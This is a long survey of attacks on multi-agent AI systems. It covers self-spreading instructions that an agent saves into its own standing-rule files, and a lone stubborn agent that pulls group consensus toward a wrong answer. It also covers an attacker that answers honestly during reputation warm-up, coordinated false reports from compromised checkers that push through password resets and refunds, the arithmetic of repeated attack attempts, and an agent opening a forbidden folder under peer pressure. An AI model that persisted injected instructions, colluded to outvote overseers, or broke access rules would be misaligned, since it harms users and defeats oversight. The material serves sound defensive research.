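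### Instructions that copy themselves

An attacker who controls one agent can try to use it to take over others. One way is a self-spreading instruction, which tells an agent to do something and to pass the whole text on. For the attack to spread, each agent must obey the text and reproduce it well enough that the next agent obeys it too. Lee and Tiwari brought the idea to multi-agent systems in *Prompt Infection* (2024). In *TAMAS* (2025), Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues describe that paper as a study of self-replicating attacks. Another early example, Morris II, spread between email assistants.

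*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), first circulated in March 2026 as ClawWorm, reports the largest of these experiments. It targets OpenClaw, a program people install to run a personal agent connected to their chat services. An OpenClaw agent reads its standing rules from text files at the start of every session. The attack gets the agent to write the malicious instruction into one of those files, where it survives restarts and carries the same authority as the owner's rules. Starting the attack requires only the right to post in a chat channel, which any member has, so the assumed access is much more realistic than the interceptor's.

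Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, 50 for each combination of five models, three routes and three harmful tasks. The instruction reached the target through a web page, an add-on package or a direct message. Each trial allowed up to three attempts of up to eight turns. A trial succeeded if the target saved the instruction, carried it out after a restart and then included it in a reply to a harmless prompt.

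Attacks succeeded in 63% of trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Add-on packages worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for direct messages and 51% for web pages. The packages were pre-installed as a scripted part of the test, which probably made that route easier.

The 63% does not measure how often a second agent picked up the instruction, because the last stage required only that the first agent repeat it. A separate test followed 90 chains of agents for up to five steps. The mean chain length was 4.8 for packages, 4.1 for web pages and 3.0 for direct messages. A package or web address stays the same however often agents share it, but a direct message passes through a language model at each step, and its wording weakened from a coordinator's order to a peer's suggestion. These chains seem to have used Minimax-M2.5, the paper's default model and the one that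 complied most often.

Zhang and colleagues also project that the instruction would end up in about 95% of 40,000 OpenClaw agents even if all of them ran on the most resistant model. The projection comes from an epidemic formula, which assumes that every agent meets five others per cycle, that each meeting is as likely to pass on the instruction as a whole trial, and that owners clean up 5% of infections per cycle. They accept that spread would be slower in real channels, where people might notice and agents would have other messages to attend to. Microsoft has tested a spreading message in a live exercise, which is better evidence of how fast one spreads in practice.

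As a defence, written warnings in the agent's own rules reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best, across four models. Blocking shell commands stopped all the harmful tasks, but agents still saved the instruction in 75% of trials and passed it on in 70%. A tester who looked only for the harmful task would have called those agents safe. Running the agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment whose file changes disappear afterwards, reduced the success rate of every stage to zero, because no changes could reach the standing rules.

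Authentication did not help in the same way, because it controls who may call the agent, and the malicious message arrives in a channel that the agent has already joined. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on GitHub. Of these, 51 required callers to authenticate and none turned on the sandbox. Published files include many templates and may not represent what most owners run.

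### One agent that never changes its view

Some groups of agents answer a question by discussing it until they more or less agree. An attacker in such a group need not give anyone instructions and can simply insist on a wrong answer. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, describe this with a model that Friedkin and Johnsen published in 1990 for human groups. Agent $i$ updates its belief as follows:

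$$b_i(t+1) = \gamma_i s_i + (1-\gamma_i)\alpha_i b_i(t) + (1-\gamma_i)(1-\alpha_i)\sum_{j} w_{ij} b_j(t)$$

Here $b_i(t)$ is the agent's belief after round $t$, given as a probability for each possible answer, and $s_i$ is the belief it held before the discussion. The stubbornness $\gamma_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how firmly the agent holds to that first belief. The resistance $\alpha_i$, also between 0 and 1, divides what is left between its current belief and the beliefs of the agents it hears from. The weight $w_{ij}$ is the share of attention that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$, and each agent's weights add up to 1. (The paper's list of symbols defines $w_{ij}$ the other way round, but the equation needs this reading.)

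Suppose three agents all talk to one another, and let $b$ be the probability that an agent gives to one particular wrong answer. Two honest agents start at 0. The attacker starts at 1 and has $\gamma = 1$, so it never moves. Give the honest agents $\gamma = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, and let each divide its attention equally between the other two. An honest agent's new belief is then

$$b(t+1) = 0.2 \times 0 + 0.4\,b(t) + 0.4\,\big(0.5\,b(t) + 0.5 \times 1\big) = 0.6\,b(t) + 0.2$$

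The two honest agents always hold the same belief, so $b(t)$ stands for both. The single attacker moves them from certainty at 0 to 0.20, 0.32, 0.39 and 0.44, and their belief settles at 0.50, an even split.

If the honest agents have no stubbornness ($\gamma = 0$), the rule becomes $b(t+1) = 0.75\,b(t) + 0.25$. Their belief reaches 0.94 after ten rounds and approaches 1. Abedini and colleagues prove more generally that a single immovable agent eventually converts every connected agent that has no attachment to its first belief.

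Position changes the outcome here too. With the original numbers, if the attacker is at the centre of a star, the honest agents hear only from it, and their belief in the wrong answer settles at 0.67. If the attacker is at the edge, that belief settles at 0.43 for the honest agent in the centre and 0.29 for the other honest agent.

### How well the model fits real agents

Abedini and colleagues ran groups of four to eight agents on six language models for ten rounds. The agents discussed 200 multiple-choice questions in ordinary language, half on common sense and half on choosing the right software tool, and reported their beliefs as probabilities. The researchers then fitted the equation to these probabilities. It explained between 85.1% and 98.2% of the variation ($R^2$) and fit worst for the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B.

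A good fit to finished discussions could just reflect flexible parameters, so the researchers also fitted the equation to the rounds up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10. $R^2$ for the predicted rounds ranged from 0.766 to 0.968. This is a better test but still an easy one, because they say beliefs usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. A rule predicting no change after round 7 might have done nearly as well.

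The results supported the predictions about position more convincingly. The researchers took the questions that every honest agent answered correctly without an attacker, and counted how often an honest agent switched from the right answer to a wrong one. In groups of six, this happened in 65% of cases with the attacker at the centre of a star network, 33% when every agent talked to every other, and 24% with the attacker at the edge of the star.

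Abedini and colleagues conclude that systems with an orchestrator, which are roughly star-shaped, have a lower safety margin than systems in which all agents talk to one another. Their figures support this when the attacker controls the orchestrator, but show that the star is safer when the attacker controls only a sub-agent. Adding honest agents generally reduced the attacker's success, though it helped least against an attacker at the centre. Yang and colleagues point out that this protection assumes some control over who can join, so a Sybil attack, in which one attacker adds many fake agents, could cancel it.

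### Scoring agents by their record

In the three-agent example, reducing the weight on the attacker from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers the honest agents' final belief in the wrong answer from 0.50 to 0.17. If the honest agents have no stubbornness, the same reduction only delays the takeover, and their belief is at 0.40 after ten rounds and still rising towards 1.

Abedini and colleagues turned this into a defence. The system's owner asks questions with known answers, scores each agent on how accurately it answers before hearing from the others, and attaches the score to its messages. The receiving agents are told to follow high-scoring agents rather than the majority. In one version, the scores come from ten warm-up questions and then stay fixed. In another, the owner updates them during the run, using a random fifth of the questions. The researchers also tested an attacker that knew when the warm-up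 took place and answered honestly until it ended. The table gives the attacker's success rate in per cent.

| Attacker and scores | Ministral-3-14B | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, no scores | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Always wrong, updated scores | 35 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Always wrong, warm-up scores | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Honest in warm-up, warm-up scores | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
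| Honest in warm-up, warm-up and updated scores | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

The scores worked well against the simple attacker, although updated scores made MiniMax-M2.5 slightly worse. Fixed scores made the patient attacker far more successful. With GPT-OSS-120B, its success rate rose from 9% with no defence to 95%, presumably because the agents obeyed the order to follow whoever had the best score. The combined version, which Abedini and colleagues present as an effective countermeasure, undid most of the damage, but three of the five models still ended up worse than with no scores.

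The defence also needs a supply of questions with known answers that an attacker can't recognise as tests. A company could score a purchasing system's mail reader by slipping false invoices into the inbox. This would be harder for an agent whose work nobody can check quickly.

### Benchmarks across several systems

A shared benchmark runs the same attacks on several systems, which removes some of the differences between separate studies. *Towards Unifying Quantitative Security Benchmarking for Multi Agent Systems* (Sharma and King, 2025) defines "agent cascading injection" as an attack that enters at one agent and compromises others that trust its output. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for this attack with 1,356 test cases, each pairing an ordinary task with one of 28 attacks. The attacker corrupts an agent's inputs, its standing instructions or its messages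 in transit to hijack the system, disrupt its work or extract confidential data. Each test has one malicious agent.

The table gives percentages for six systems running on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Programming tasks solved without attack | Hijacked, programming | Hijacked, mathematics | Data extracted, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAMEL | 14 | 20 | 7 | 26 |
| AgentVerse | 58 | 48 | 27 | 80 |
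| AutoGen | 51 | 81 | 19 | 78 |
| Self Consistency | 53 | 95 | 28 | 80 |
| LLM Debate | 54 | 100 | 17 | 80 |
| MetaGPT | 51 | 100 | not reported | 80 |

The attack success rate against LLM Debate, in which agents criticise one another's solutions, ranges from 17% in mathematics to 100% in programming, so a single score for a system would mean little. CAMEL appears safest, but it solves only 14% of the programming tasks when nobody attacks it. An and colleagues acknowledge that it often fails to carry out the attacker's instructions because it fails to carry out instructions generally. Attack success rates should therefore always be reported with the system's score on ordinary work.

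Knowing which toolkit a system uses also reveals little about its safety. He and colleagues inserted their unwanted function in 97.6% of HumanEval tasks in a chain built with Camel, which does so well here. They used a different model, attack and arrangement of agents, any of which could explain the gap.

An and colleagues also tested defences on programming tasks in a separate set of runs. Repeating the user's task to the agents cut hijacking in MetaGPT from 79% to 10% but raised data extraction from 60% to 72%, because those attacks were worded as part of the task. A checking agent called AGrail cut hijacking to 12%, but MetaGPT then solved only 7% of ordinary tasks, down from 58%. After each step, the researchers' own method keeps only the information the task needs. It stopped hijacking in MetaGPT and reduced data extraction to 10%, but in AgentVerse it raised disruption from 60% to 74%.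 Testing these defences against only one type of attack could therefore have led to recommending the wrong one.

TAMAS covers attacks that need more than one bad agent, such as agents colluding or agents with similar jobs contradicting each other to stall the work. It has 300 attack cases in education, law, finance, healthcare and news, and Kavathekar and colleagues ran them on ten models. Each attack type has only 50 cases, so small differences between models could easily be noise. In several of the attacks, the attacker also adds a harmful tool to the agents' toolkit, and a direct injection succeeds when an agent calls that tool. A company that controls which tools its agents have would already have blocked the attacker from adding it.

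These experiments do not show that the connections between agents caused the failures. Yang et al. recommend removing a connection and rerunning the attack, provided the security property still makes sense without that connection. If the success rate stays the same, the weakness is in the single agent. He et al. report no such comparison, and a lone GPT-4o might also refuse most questions after receiving a message that the questions are risky.

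Newer benchmarks test the protocols that agents from different developers use to exchange tasks. One of them, A2ASecBench, attacks the objects and events of the Agent2Agent protocol and checks the resulting state of the system, according to *Agent-Canary-Mas* (2026). *Agent-Canary-Mas* uses matched pairs of tasks that have the same model, connections and tools and differ only in the protocol objects that a participant controls. This makes it much easier to tell what caused a difference between two runs.

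## Automated search for the weakest agents in a system

Which agent a tester attacks can matter more than how the attack is worded. The interceptor built by He and colleagues did far better against the last speaker in a discussion than against the second, and there were only three agents to choose from. A system of 20 agents has 190 possible pairs and over a million possible groups. The tester must also try each group on many tasks, because agents behave differently from run to run.

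MAStrike, a search method released in June 2026, uses a limited number of trials to estimate how much each agent adds to an attacker's success, then picks a small group of agents for the attack. A language model writes false reports for the group to send and revises them until the attack works or the attempts run out.

### What an agent is worth to an attacker

Let $A$ be the set of $n$ agents that an attacker could compromise. A coalition $C$ is any group of them, including the empty group. Its value $v(C)$ is the attack success rate, over a fixed set of malicious tasks, when exactly the members of $C$ are compromised. MAStrike scores each agent with the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing out what a group achieves among its members:

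$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq A \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the increase in the success rate when agent $i$ joins the coalition. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ come before $i$ if the attacker compromises all the agents one by one in random order. The Shapley value is therefore the average increase from adding agent $i$, over all possible orders.

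A second number, the pairwise interaction index, measures whether two agents are worth more together than apart:

$$I_{ij} = \sum_{C \subseteq A \setminus \{i,j\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i,j\}) - v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C \cup \{j\}) + v(C)\big]$$

In an invented example, the company with the purchasing system adds two checking agents. One compares each invoice with a purchase order, the other compares the bank account with the supplier's file, and the coordinator orders a payment when both approve. The company pays no false invoices when neither checker is compromised, 10% when either one is, and 70% when both are. Whichever checker the attacker compromises first adds 0.1 to the share of false invoices paid, and the second adds 0.6, so each has a Shapley value of 0.35, the average of the two. The interaction between the checkers is 0.7 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0.5.

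Most of the protection comes from each checker catching what the other misses, so an attacker who compromises both removes most of it. A red team that compromised one agent at a time would not test for this. It would report 10% for each and might well call the system sound. If the two checkers run on the same model and read the same email, that email might mislead them both. The company should give them separate sources of information before spending money on making either one more capable.

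The Shapley values alone would not have revealed this. In the table, three invented systems have the same Shapley values and need different repairs.

| How the two agents are related | Success with one compromised | Success with both compromised | Shapley value of each | Interaction | Success after securing one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each checks the other's work | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
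| They fail separately | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Either one is enough for the attack | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.70 | 0.70 |

In the last system, securing one agent achieves nothing until the company secures the other as well.

### How MAStrike searches

The formulas require testing every coalition of agents, and the number of coalitions doubles with each extra agent. MAStrike's smallest test system has six agents that the attacker may compromise, and the researchers tested all 64 coalitions. In the larger systems they sampled 64 coalitions, mostly of up to three agents. This sampling suits tests of an attacker who can compromise two agents, but it could undervalue an agent that matters only in a group of five.

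With the scores in hand, MAStrike works in a loop:

1. It selects a coalition whose members have high scores and reinforce one another.
2. The attacking model, normally Gemini 3.1 Pro, writes a manipulation for each compromised agent that fits the agent's role and agrees with what the others will report. The whole system then runs.
3. A judge checks whether the system rejected the request and whether it called the tool that the attacker wanted it to call.
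4. If the attack failed, the attacking model works out which honest agent blocked it and on what evidence.
5. It revises the manipulations to deal with that agent and tries again, up to three rounds in all.

In the finance tests, the loop needed an average of 1.48 runs of the system per attack. That figure can't include the runs used to compute the Shapley values. With four workflows of 20 tasks each and 64 coalitions, running each task just once per coalition takes 5,120 runs for each test system.

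### The test systems

MAStrike introduces three systems, modelled on a bank's customer service, a software company and a sales department. In each system, a chief orchestrator delegates to three group orchestrators, and each of them manages a set of specialist agents. Two groups investigate a request, and the third carries it out if the investigation clears it.

In the bank, one investigating group checks the customer's identity, transactions and recent logins, while the other checks the device, the account's fraud history and the bank's policies. The software company has 20 agents. Its technical group covers areas such as security and testing, and its management group looks for tickets, approvals and release dates. In the sales department, some agents gather a customer's history and others check privacy rules and refund limits. The tools imitate real products such as Jira, Gmail, Salesforce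 and PayPal, and each specialist has only the tools for its role.

The researchers wrote ten types of malicious request for each system that the honest system should block. They compromised two agents per attack and compared MAStrike with four earlier methods: the fixed hostile instructions from TAMAS, a set of templates for colluding agents, a program that rewrites agents' role descriptions, and the interceptor of He and colleagues.

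### Results by model and domain

Averaged over ten categories of risk, MAStrike succeeded in 61.8% of attacks when Claude Opus 4.7 ran all the agents, 55.6% with GPT-5.5 and 51.0% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The best earlier method succeeded in 1.0%, 2.8% and 19.4%, respectively. These results don't show that Opus 4.7 is the least safe of the three, because MAStrike developed its attacks against Opus 4.7 and then reused them unchanged on the others.

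The table compares the attacks with the systems' performance on ordinary work. The figures are percentages, averaged over the categories in each domain.

| Model and measure | Bank | Software company | Sales department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, ordinary tasks completed | 88 | 98 | 33 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, attacks successful | 76 | 75 | 29 |
| GPT-5.5, ordinary tasks completed | 87 | 94 | 24 |
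| GPT-5.5, attacks successful | 60 | 89 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary tasks completed | 84 | 91 | 48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, attacks successful | 47 | 87 | 20 |

The sales department looks the safest, but it also fails at most of its normal work, as CAMEL does in *ACIArena*. With Opus 4.7, it completed none of the legitimate tasks involving deals, yet approved unauthorised deals in 25% of attacks. The two scores use different tasks and different tests of success, so they don't show that the system is more likely to approve unauthorised deals than legitimate ones.

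The earlier methods did so badly that there is some reason to doubt the comparison. The interceptor from He and colleagues scored zero in every category with every model. This is odd because even fixed hostile instructions defeated Gemini 3.1 Pro 15% of the time. The interceptor may not suit systems with this many checks, or the researchers running the comparison may have adapted it poorly.

### How two agents outvote the rest

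In one attack on the bank, the request was to reset a customer's password to one the attacker had chosen. The login came from an unfamiliar device and location. The attacker had compromised the agent that verifies identity and the agent that judges devices, and both reported no problems. The uncompromised agent that reviews account activity flagged the recent changes as risky, but the system still reset the password.

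An attack on the software company removed security scans from the steps that can stop a release. Three honest agents objected that safety gates, the right scope or the final approval were missing. The compromised security engineer and change manager raised no objections, and the release went out. In the sales department, the system refunded $192,000 to a customer whose recorded payments totaled $153,600. Two agents had vouched for the refund, one on the payment history and one on the refund policy.

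In the first two cases, the system already had the evidence needed to stop the attack. The checks were independent, but the orchestrators could proceed despite any single warning. A program that blocked the action whenever any required check failed would have stopped both attacks, but it would also block legitimate work whenever a checker raised a false alarm.

### How much the selection contributes

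MAStrike's success rate rose steadily as the researchers let it compromise more agents. Some earlier methods did worse with more agents, because the compromised agents contradicted one another and the honest ones noticed. The developers take MAStrike's lead at every number of compromised agents as proof that Shapley values pick better targets. But MAStrike also writes better-coordinated messages, which could also explain its lead. Sending its messages through randomly chosen agents would separate the two effects.

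The scores do support the narrower claim that a few agents accounted for most of the attackers' success, and that these agents differed from task to task. The agent that retrieves transactions was critical for attacks on payments and nearly irrelevant to other attacks. Two high-scoring agents did not always make a good pair of targets. In attacks that leaked personal data from the software company, the data engineer and the reliability engineer both scored highly, but compromising them together added little.

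The developers also ran several of Salesforce's commercial guardrails, programs that flag unsafe behaviour, on records of three coordinated attacks on the sales department. The records contained more than 1,000 conversational turns. Some guardrails were twice as accurate for one coalition as for another, and accuracy differed by 15% between categories of risk. The developers give no overall detection rate, so the test shows that coverage was uneven but not how good it was. Many of the misses involved a series of decisions that each looked reasonable.

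*ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing groups of agents, classifies collusion as "hidden" when a coalition gains an advantage but its coordination leaves no detectable trace.

### What the attacker already has

MAStrike's attacker knows how the agents connect, sees their messages and can compromise several agents of its choice. It isn't allowed to compromise the agent that has the target tool, because that would make the test trivial. Few outsiders have this much access, and anyone who can rewrite two agents' instructions might also be able to rewrite those of the agent with the tool.

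The 61.8% is therefore a poor estimate of a company's risk from outsiders. The search is more useful for helping the system's owner find its weakest agents, since the owner knows the structure, can read the messages and can do thousands of runs on a copy.

Other automated searches need less access to the system. ReMAS, the method in *Black-Box Red-Teaming of Multi-Agent Systems via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), works from outside the system and trains a model by trial and error to extract the hidden instructions of sub-agents. One stage rewrites the request, and another wraps it so that the system routes it to the intended sub-agent. The method aims only at disclosure, which is usually easier to obtain than getting the system to make a payment.

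*ATLAS* describes a search over delegation paths. The search treats the attack as a series of moves, estimates how likely each move is to lead to eventual success, and tries another path when an agent agrees to a request but doesn't carry it out. Across four simulated business settings and four models, it reached 85.9% of its goals with an average of 5.7 queries each. The best earlier method reached 82.5% with 10.7 queries, so the reduction in queries is larger than the gain in success rate.

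In a wider comparison of ten models, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of the attacks. MAStrike's attacks on that model's successor succeeded far more often. The tasks differ too, but the main reason is probably the attacker's access. A careful model can refuse a request that it recognises as harmful, but it is much less likely to recognise one when two trusted agents have supplied false evidence that the request is fine.

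### Cheaper ways to choose a target

A tester who can't afford to compute Shapley values could instead change one agent at a time. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this leave-one-out method with Shapley values on teams of four to six agents. The study measured how much each agent contributed to ordinary work, so its results apply to attacks only by analogy. The two rankings agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 depending on how the researchers changed the agents. Leave-one-out used between 2.2 and 11.9 times fewer tokens (the units of text that models process and providers bill for).

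The agreement was much weaker in a test of office work where two agents had the same role, with correlations falling to between 0.10 and 0.50. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains why with an extreme case. If three agents give the same perfect answer, removing any one changes nothing, so leave-one-out scores all three at zero, while the Shapley value divides the credit equally. A security tester who started with both agents compromised in the third system in the table of invented examples would make a similar mistake. Securing either agent alone would change nothing, so both would look harmless.

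Lu and colleagues also tested a shortcut that takes even less compute, in which a language model reads the record and predicts what would have happened without a given agent. On planning tasks set in the game Minecraft, the predictions differed from real runs in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the system failed. Stronger models weren't consistently more accurate.

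Their results also show that an agent's importance depends on what the tester measures. In a medical system, replacing the model behind the specialist agent slightly reduced diagnostic accuracy but gave the largest improvement in ethics scores. An attacker may therefore target an agent that contributes little to ordinary work.

An agent's position in the network is a rougher guide, but using it requires no search. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), an attacker plants agents that never change their minds in a large population that has settled on a convention. Overturning the convention never required more planted agents when they held the most connected positions than when they were placed at random. The most connected agents are therefore a sensible first guess in groups that decide by discussion. But connectivity can't explain MAStrike's finding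 that the critical agents change with the task, because the connections stay the same.

### Changing the architecture and keeping the model

A tester can also look for weaknesses in the design as a whole. The tester needs to run the same model in every design being compared, because a careful model could otherwise make a poor design look good.

*Agent-Fence* (Puppala, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested eight well-known agent designs on one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The designs answered 91 research questions over several turns while the experimenters gradually introduced 14 classes of attack. A run counted as a security break if the agent used a tool without permission or in an unsafe way, obeyed someone without authority, let the attacker alter its memory or goals, or gave a wrong answer traceable to the attack in the record. Average break rates ranged from 0.29 for LangGraph to 0.51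 for AutoGPT.

Delegation explains less of that range than the test's name might suggest. The designs also differ in their tools, memory and how readily they retry, and some don't delegate by default. Puppala and colleagues report that attacks on delegation caused breaks in 18% of runs under standard settings and 46% under looser ones, which suggests that the limits on delegation matter a good deal. They also turned delegation off for two designs, which is the obvious check, but give no figure for the result.

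Their labels also conflict with their averages. They mark all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which by their rule requires a break rate of at least 30%, but they report an average below 20% for that class of attack. The overall ranking may still hold, but the results for single attack classes need correction before anyone relies on them.

Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They gave 13 arrangements of the same model harmful requests taken unchanged from existing single-agent tests. The attacker is a malicious user who can only type requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful tasks that GPT-4o completed. In the mesh, all the agents communicate directly without an orchestrator.

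| Arrangement | Browser tasks | Programming tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Orchestrator and one executor | 5.0 | 14.4 | 2.3 |
| Orchestrator and four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain of four specialists | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh of four specialists | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

In a browser, dividing the work among specialists increased the harm, apparently because each specialist received an instruction such as clicking a button and never saw its purpose. Delegating to a single executor did not increase the harm. Agents in the mesh could see the whole request and refused it at the planning stage 78% of the time, compared with 45% for the orchestrator with specialists.

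In programming, the chain was the worst arrangement. Its agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested code in that order, so a harmful request looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. Refusals at the planning stage fell from 84.4% with a single agent to 8.1% in the chain. The desktop results are weaker evidence because there were only 44 harmful tasks and the systems completed almost none of the ordinary ones.

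When a model's safety training was strong, the model mattered more than the arrangement. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful programming tasks in any arrangement and at most 3% of the browser tasks. Qwen3-VL completed 9% of the browser tasks alone and 40% with two specialists. Hagag and colleagues did not test planted documents or compromised agents, and MAStrike's results with Opus 4.7 suggest that strong models don't offer the same protection there.

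Any ranking of designs also depends on how hard the tester has tried to break each one. In *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stars, chains and branching networks were each the weakest structure for at least one model. The gaps between structures narrowed once the researchers optimised where in the system they placed the attack.

In *Don't Trust Your Upstream* (2025), two attacks that succeeded against single agents in 37% to 77% of cases failed every time against three multi-agent systems. The attacks had been designed for single agents, so a tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that adding agents solves the problem.

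## Repeated attempts, repeated claims and induced loops

An attack that fails once may succeed when repeated, because a language model can respond differently to the same text from one run to the next. Trying the same attack many times is one of three different things that researchers call "repetition". An attacker can also have several agents repeat a claim or an action, in the hope that another agent will follow them, or make agents repeat their own actions until the time or money runs out.

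### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose an attack works with probability $p$ on each try, and the tries are independent, so that no try changes the chances of the next. All $k$ tries fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so at least one succeeds with probability

$$P_k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

If an attack has a 5% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 20 tries is $1-0.95^{20}$, or about 64%. In the other 36% of cases, a tester who tries 20 times sees no success and may well call the system safe.

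But published success rates are usually averages over many tasks, and the formula can be badly wrong when $p$ is an average. If an attack always works on one task in twenty and never works on the other nineteen, the average is also 5%, but repeating the attack doesn't make it work on any more tasks. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the attack works at least once, for three invented systems with the same average.

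| Chance per try | 1 try | 5 tries | 20 tries | 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 5 | 23 | 64 | 99 |
| 10% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 5 | 20 | 44 | 50 |
| 100% on one task in twenty, 0% on the rest | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The top row is an upper limit as long as the tries are independent. The curve of $P_k$ against $p$ flattens as $p$ rises, so for a given average $p$, variation between tasks can only lower the average $P_k$. The red team in the purchasing example made ten tries on each of 20 invoice runs and got a payment in 15% of tries. The formula predicts at least one payment in 80% of runs, but the team got one in only 60%. Some runs were probably much harder to attack than others, though 20 runs are too few to be sure.

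Repeated attempts are no longer independent when agents remember things, and in a multi-agent system this can greatly help the attacker. Suppose a false invoice must fool both the mail reader and the coordinator, and each falls for it 5% of the time, independently of the other. If every attempt starts from scratch, both agents must err on the same attempt, which happens 0.25% of the time, so 40 attempts give the attacker about a 10% chance of success. If the mail reader instead saves the false claim in notes that the coordinator consults, the attacker can use 20 emails to fool the mail reader and another 20 to get the coordinator to reread the notes, which raises the chance to about 41%.

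An orchestrator that retries failed steps also gives the attacker extra attempts without another email. If the coordinator sends a refused task to the payer three times in total, a single email's chance of success rises from 5% to 14%. Memory can also help the defender. If each failure makes the agent more cautious and halves the next attempt's chance of success, an attacker who starts at 5% never gets above 10% in total. People who receive repeated approval requests may instead become more likely to approve them, because they get tired.

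### Early measurements of repeated attempts

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports figures for both single and repeated attack attempts. CAISI staff tested an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces where an agent encounters indirect prompt injections while doing a user's task. They used five malicious goals. The mildest was to send a harmless email to a stranger, and the worst was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom.

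The average success rate was 57% with one try per attack and 80% with 25 tries. If every case had a 57% chance of success per try, 25 tries would have succeeded in practically all of them. Even with a 5% chance per try, an attack would succeed at least once in 25 tries 72% of the time. The 20% of cases where every try failed were therefore probably mostly ones where the attack almost never worked. CAISI's breakdown by goal fits this, since success rates varied widely. Attempts to get the agent to download and run a malicious script often worked, while attempts to steal files worked much less often.

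Adapting the attack made an even larger difference. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then tested them on the remaining tasks. The strongest existing attack had succeeded in 11% of cases, and the strongest new one succeeded in 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three workplaces. A tester who had repeated only the old attack would have learned little about what a patient attacker could do.

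*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a month-long public competition in which expert red teamers made 1.8 million prompt-injection attacks on agents running on 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks, about 3%, got an agent to violate its deployment policies. This 3% is not a suitable value for $p$ in the formula, because the attempts are not independent. Competitors can learn from failures, choose their targets and reuse what works.

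The organisers then used the competition's data to build a benchmark, and its attacks succeeded nearly 100% of the time against all the agents tested. The 3% figure is much lower because it covers every attack submitted, including those that didn't work. An attacker with access to a collection of proven attacks has no reason to use the others. Zou and colleagues also found that more capable models were hardly any more robust.

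These figures are dated. CAISI's model is from October 2024, and the competition's models are from 2025 at the latest. CAISI attacked a single agent, and Zou and colleagues describe agents bound by deployment policies rather than teams of agents. More recently, *AgentWorm* reported success in 63% of trials, with up to three attempts in each. If the attempts were independent, the average success rate for a single attempt was at least 28%, so the published figure may be about twice the rate for one attempt.

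### Teammates who change their minds

Getting several agents to repeat something is a different kind of attack because it changes the evidence the target sees. An attacker who controls several agents can have them corroborate the same falsehood, but agents may also influence one another with no attacker involved. Laurmaa, a research engineer at the security company Check Point, describes the company's experiment on this in *AI agents fall for peer group pressure*, which Check Point published in October 2026.

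The experimenters assigned an agent to a finance team and told it not to open a certain folder. The agent needed a file in that folder to finish its report, so the correct behaviour was to say it was blocked and ask for help. Before each step, it read a message board with updates from ten teammates. Only the tested agent was a language model. The experimenters had written the teammates' messages in advance, which let them repeat each condition hundreds of times and change one thing at a time.

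The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent opened the folder. Each series of runs had its own baseline.

| What the teammates did | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Insisted that the ban was over and that several of them had read the file | 33 | 11 |
| Argued that three blocked tickets cost more than a brief look | 33 | 9 |
| Asked for the favour in return for earlier help | 33 | 17 |
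| One teammate agreed to obey the rule, then opened the folder | 33 | 48 |
| Four teammates did so | 44 | 74 |
| Eight teammates did so | 44 | 98 |

Direct pressure made the agent stick more firmly to the rule. When a teammate cited costs, the agent replied that the rule was "categorical". But when eight teammates changed their minds without giving reasons or asking for anything, the agent almost always followed them.

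@IT's *「AIは仲間がルールを破ると自分も破る」 違反率98％の実験結果が人間過ぎた*, an article in the Japanese trade press, cautions that the experiment covers one model in one controlled scenario. Laurmaa identifies the model only as a leading one. The experimenters also adjusted the scenario until the agent broke the rule about half the time. This is good practice because it lets the experiment detect pressure in either direction, but it means that neither 44% nor 98% is an estimate of how often agents break rules at work. An agent that almost never opens the folder on its own might open it hardly more often when its teammates do.

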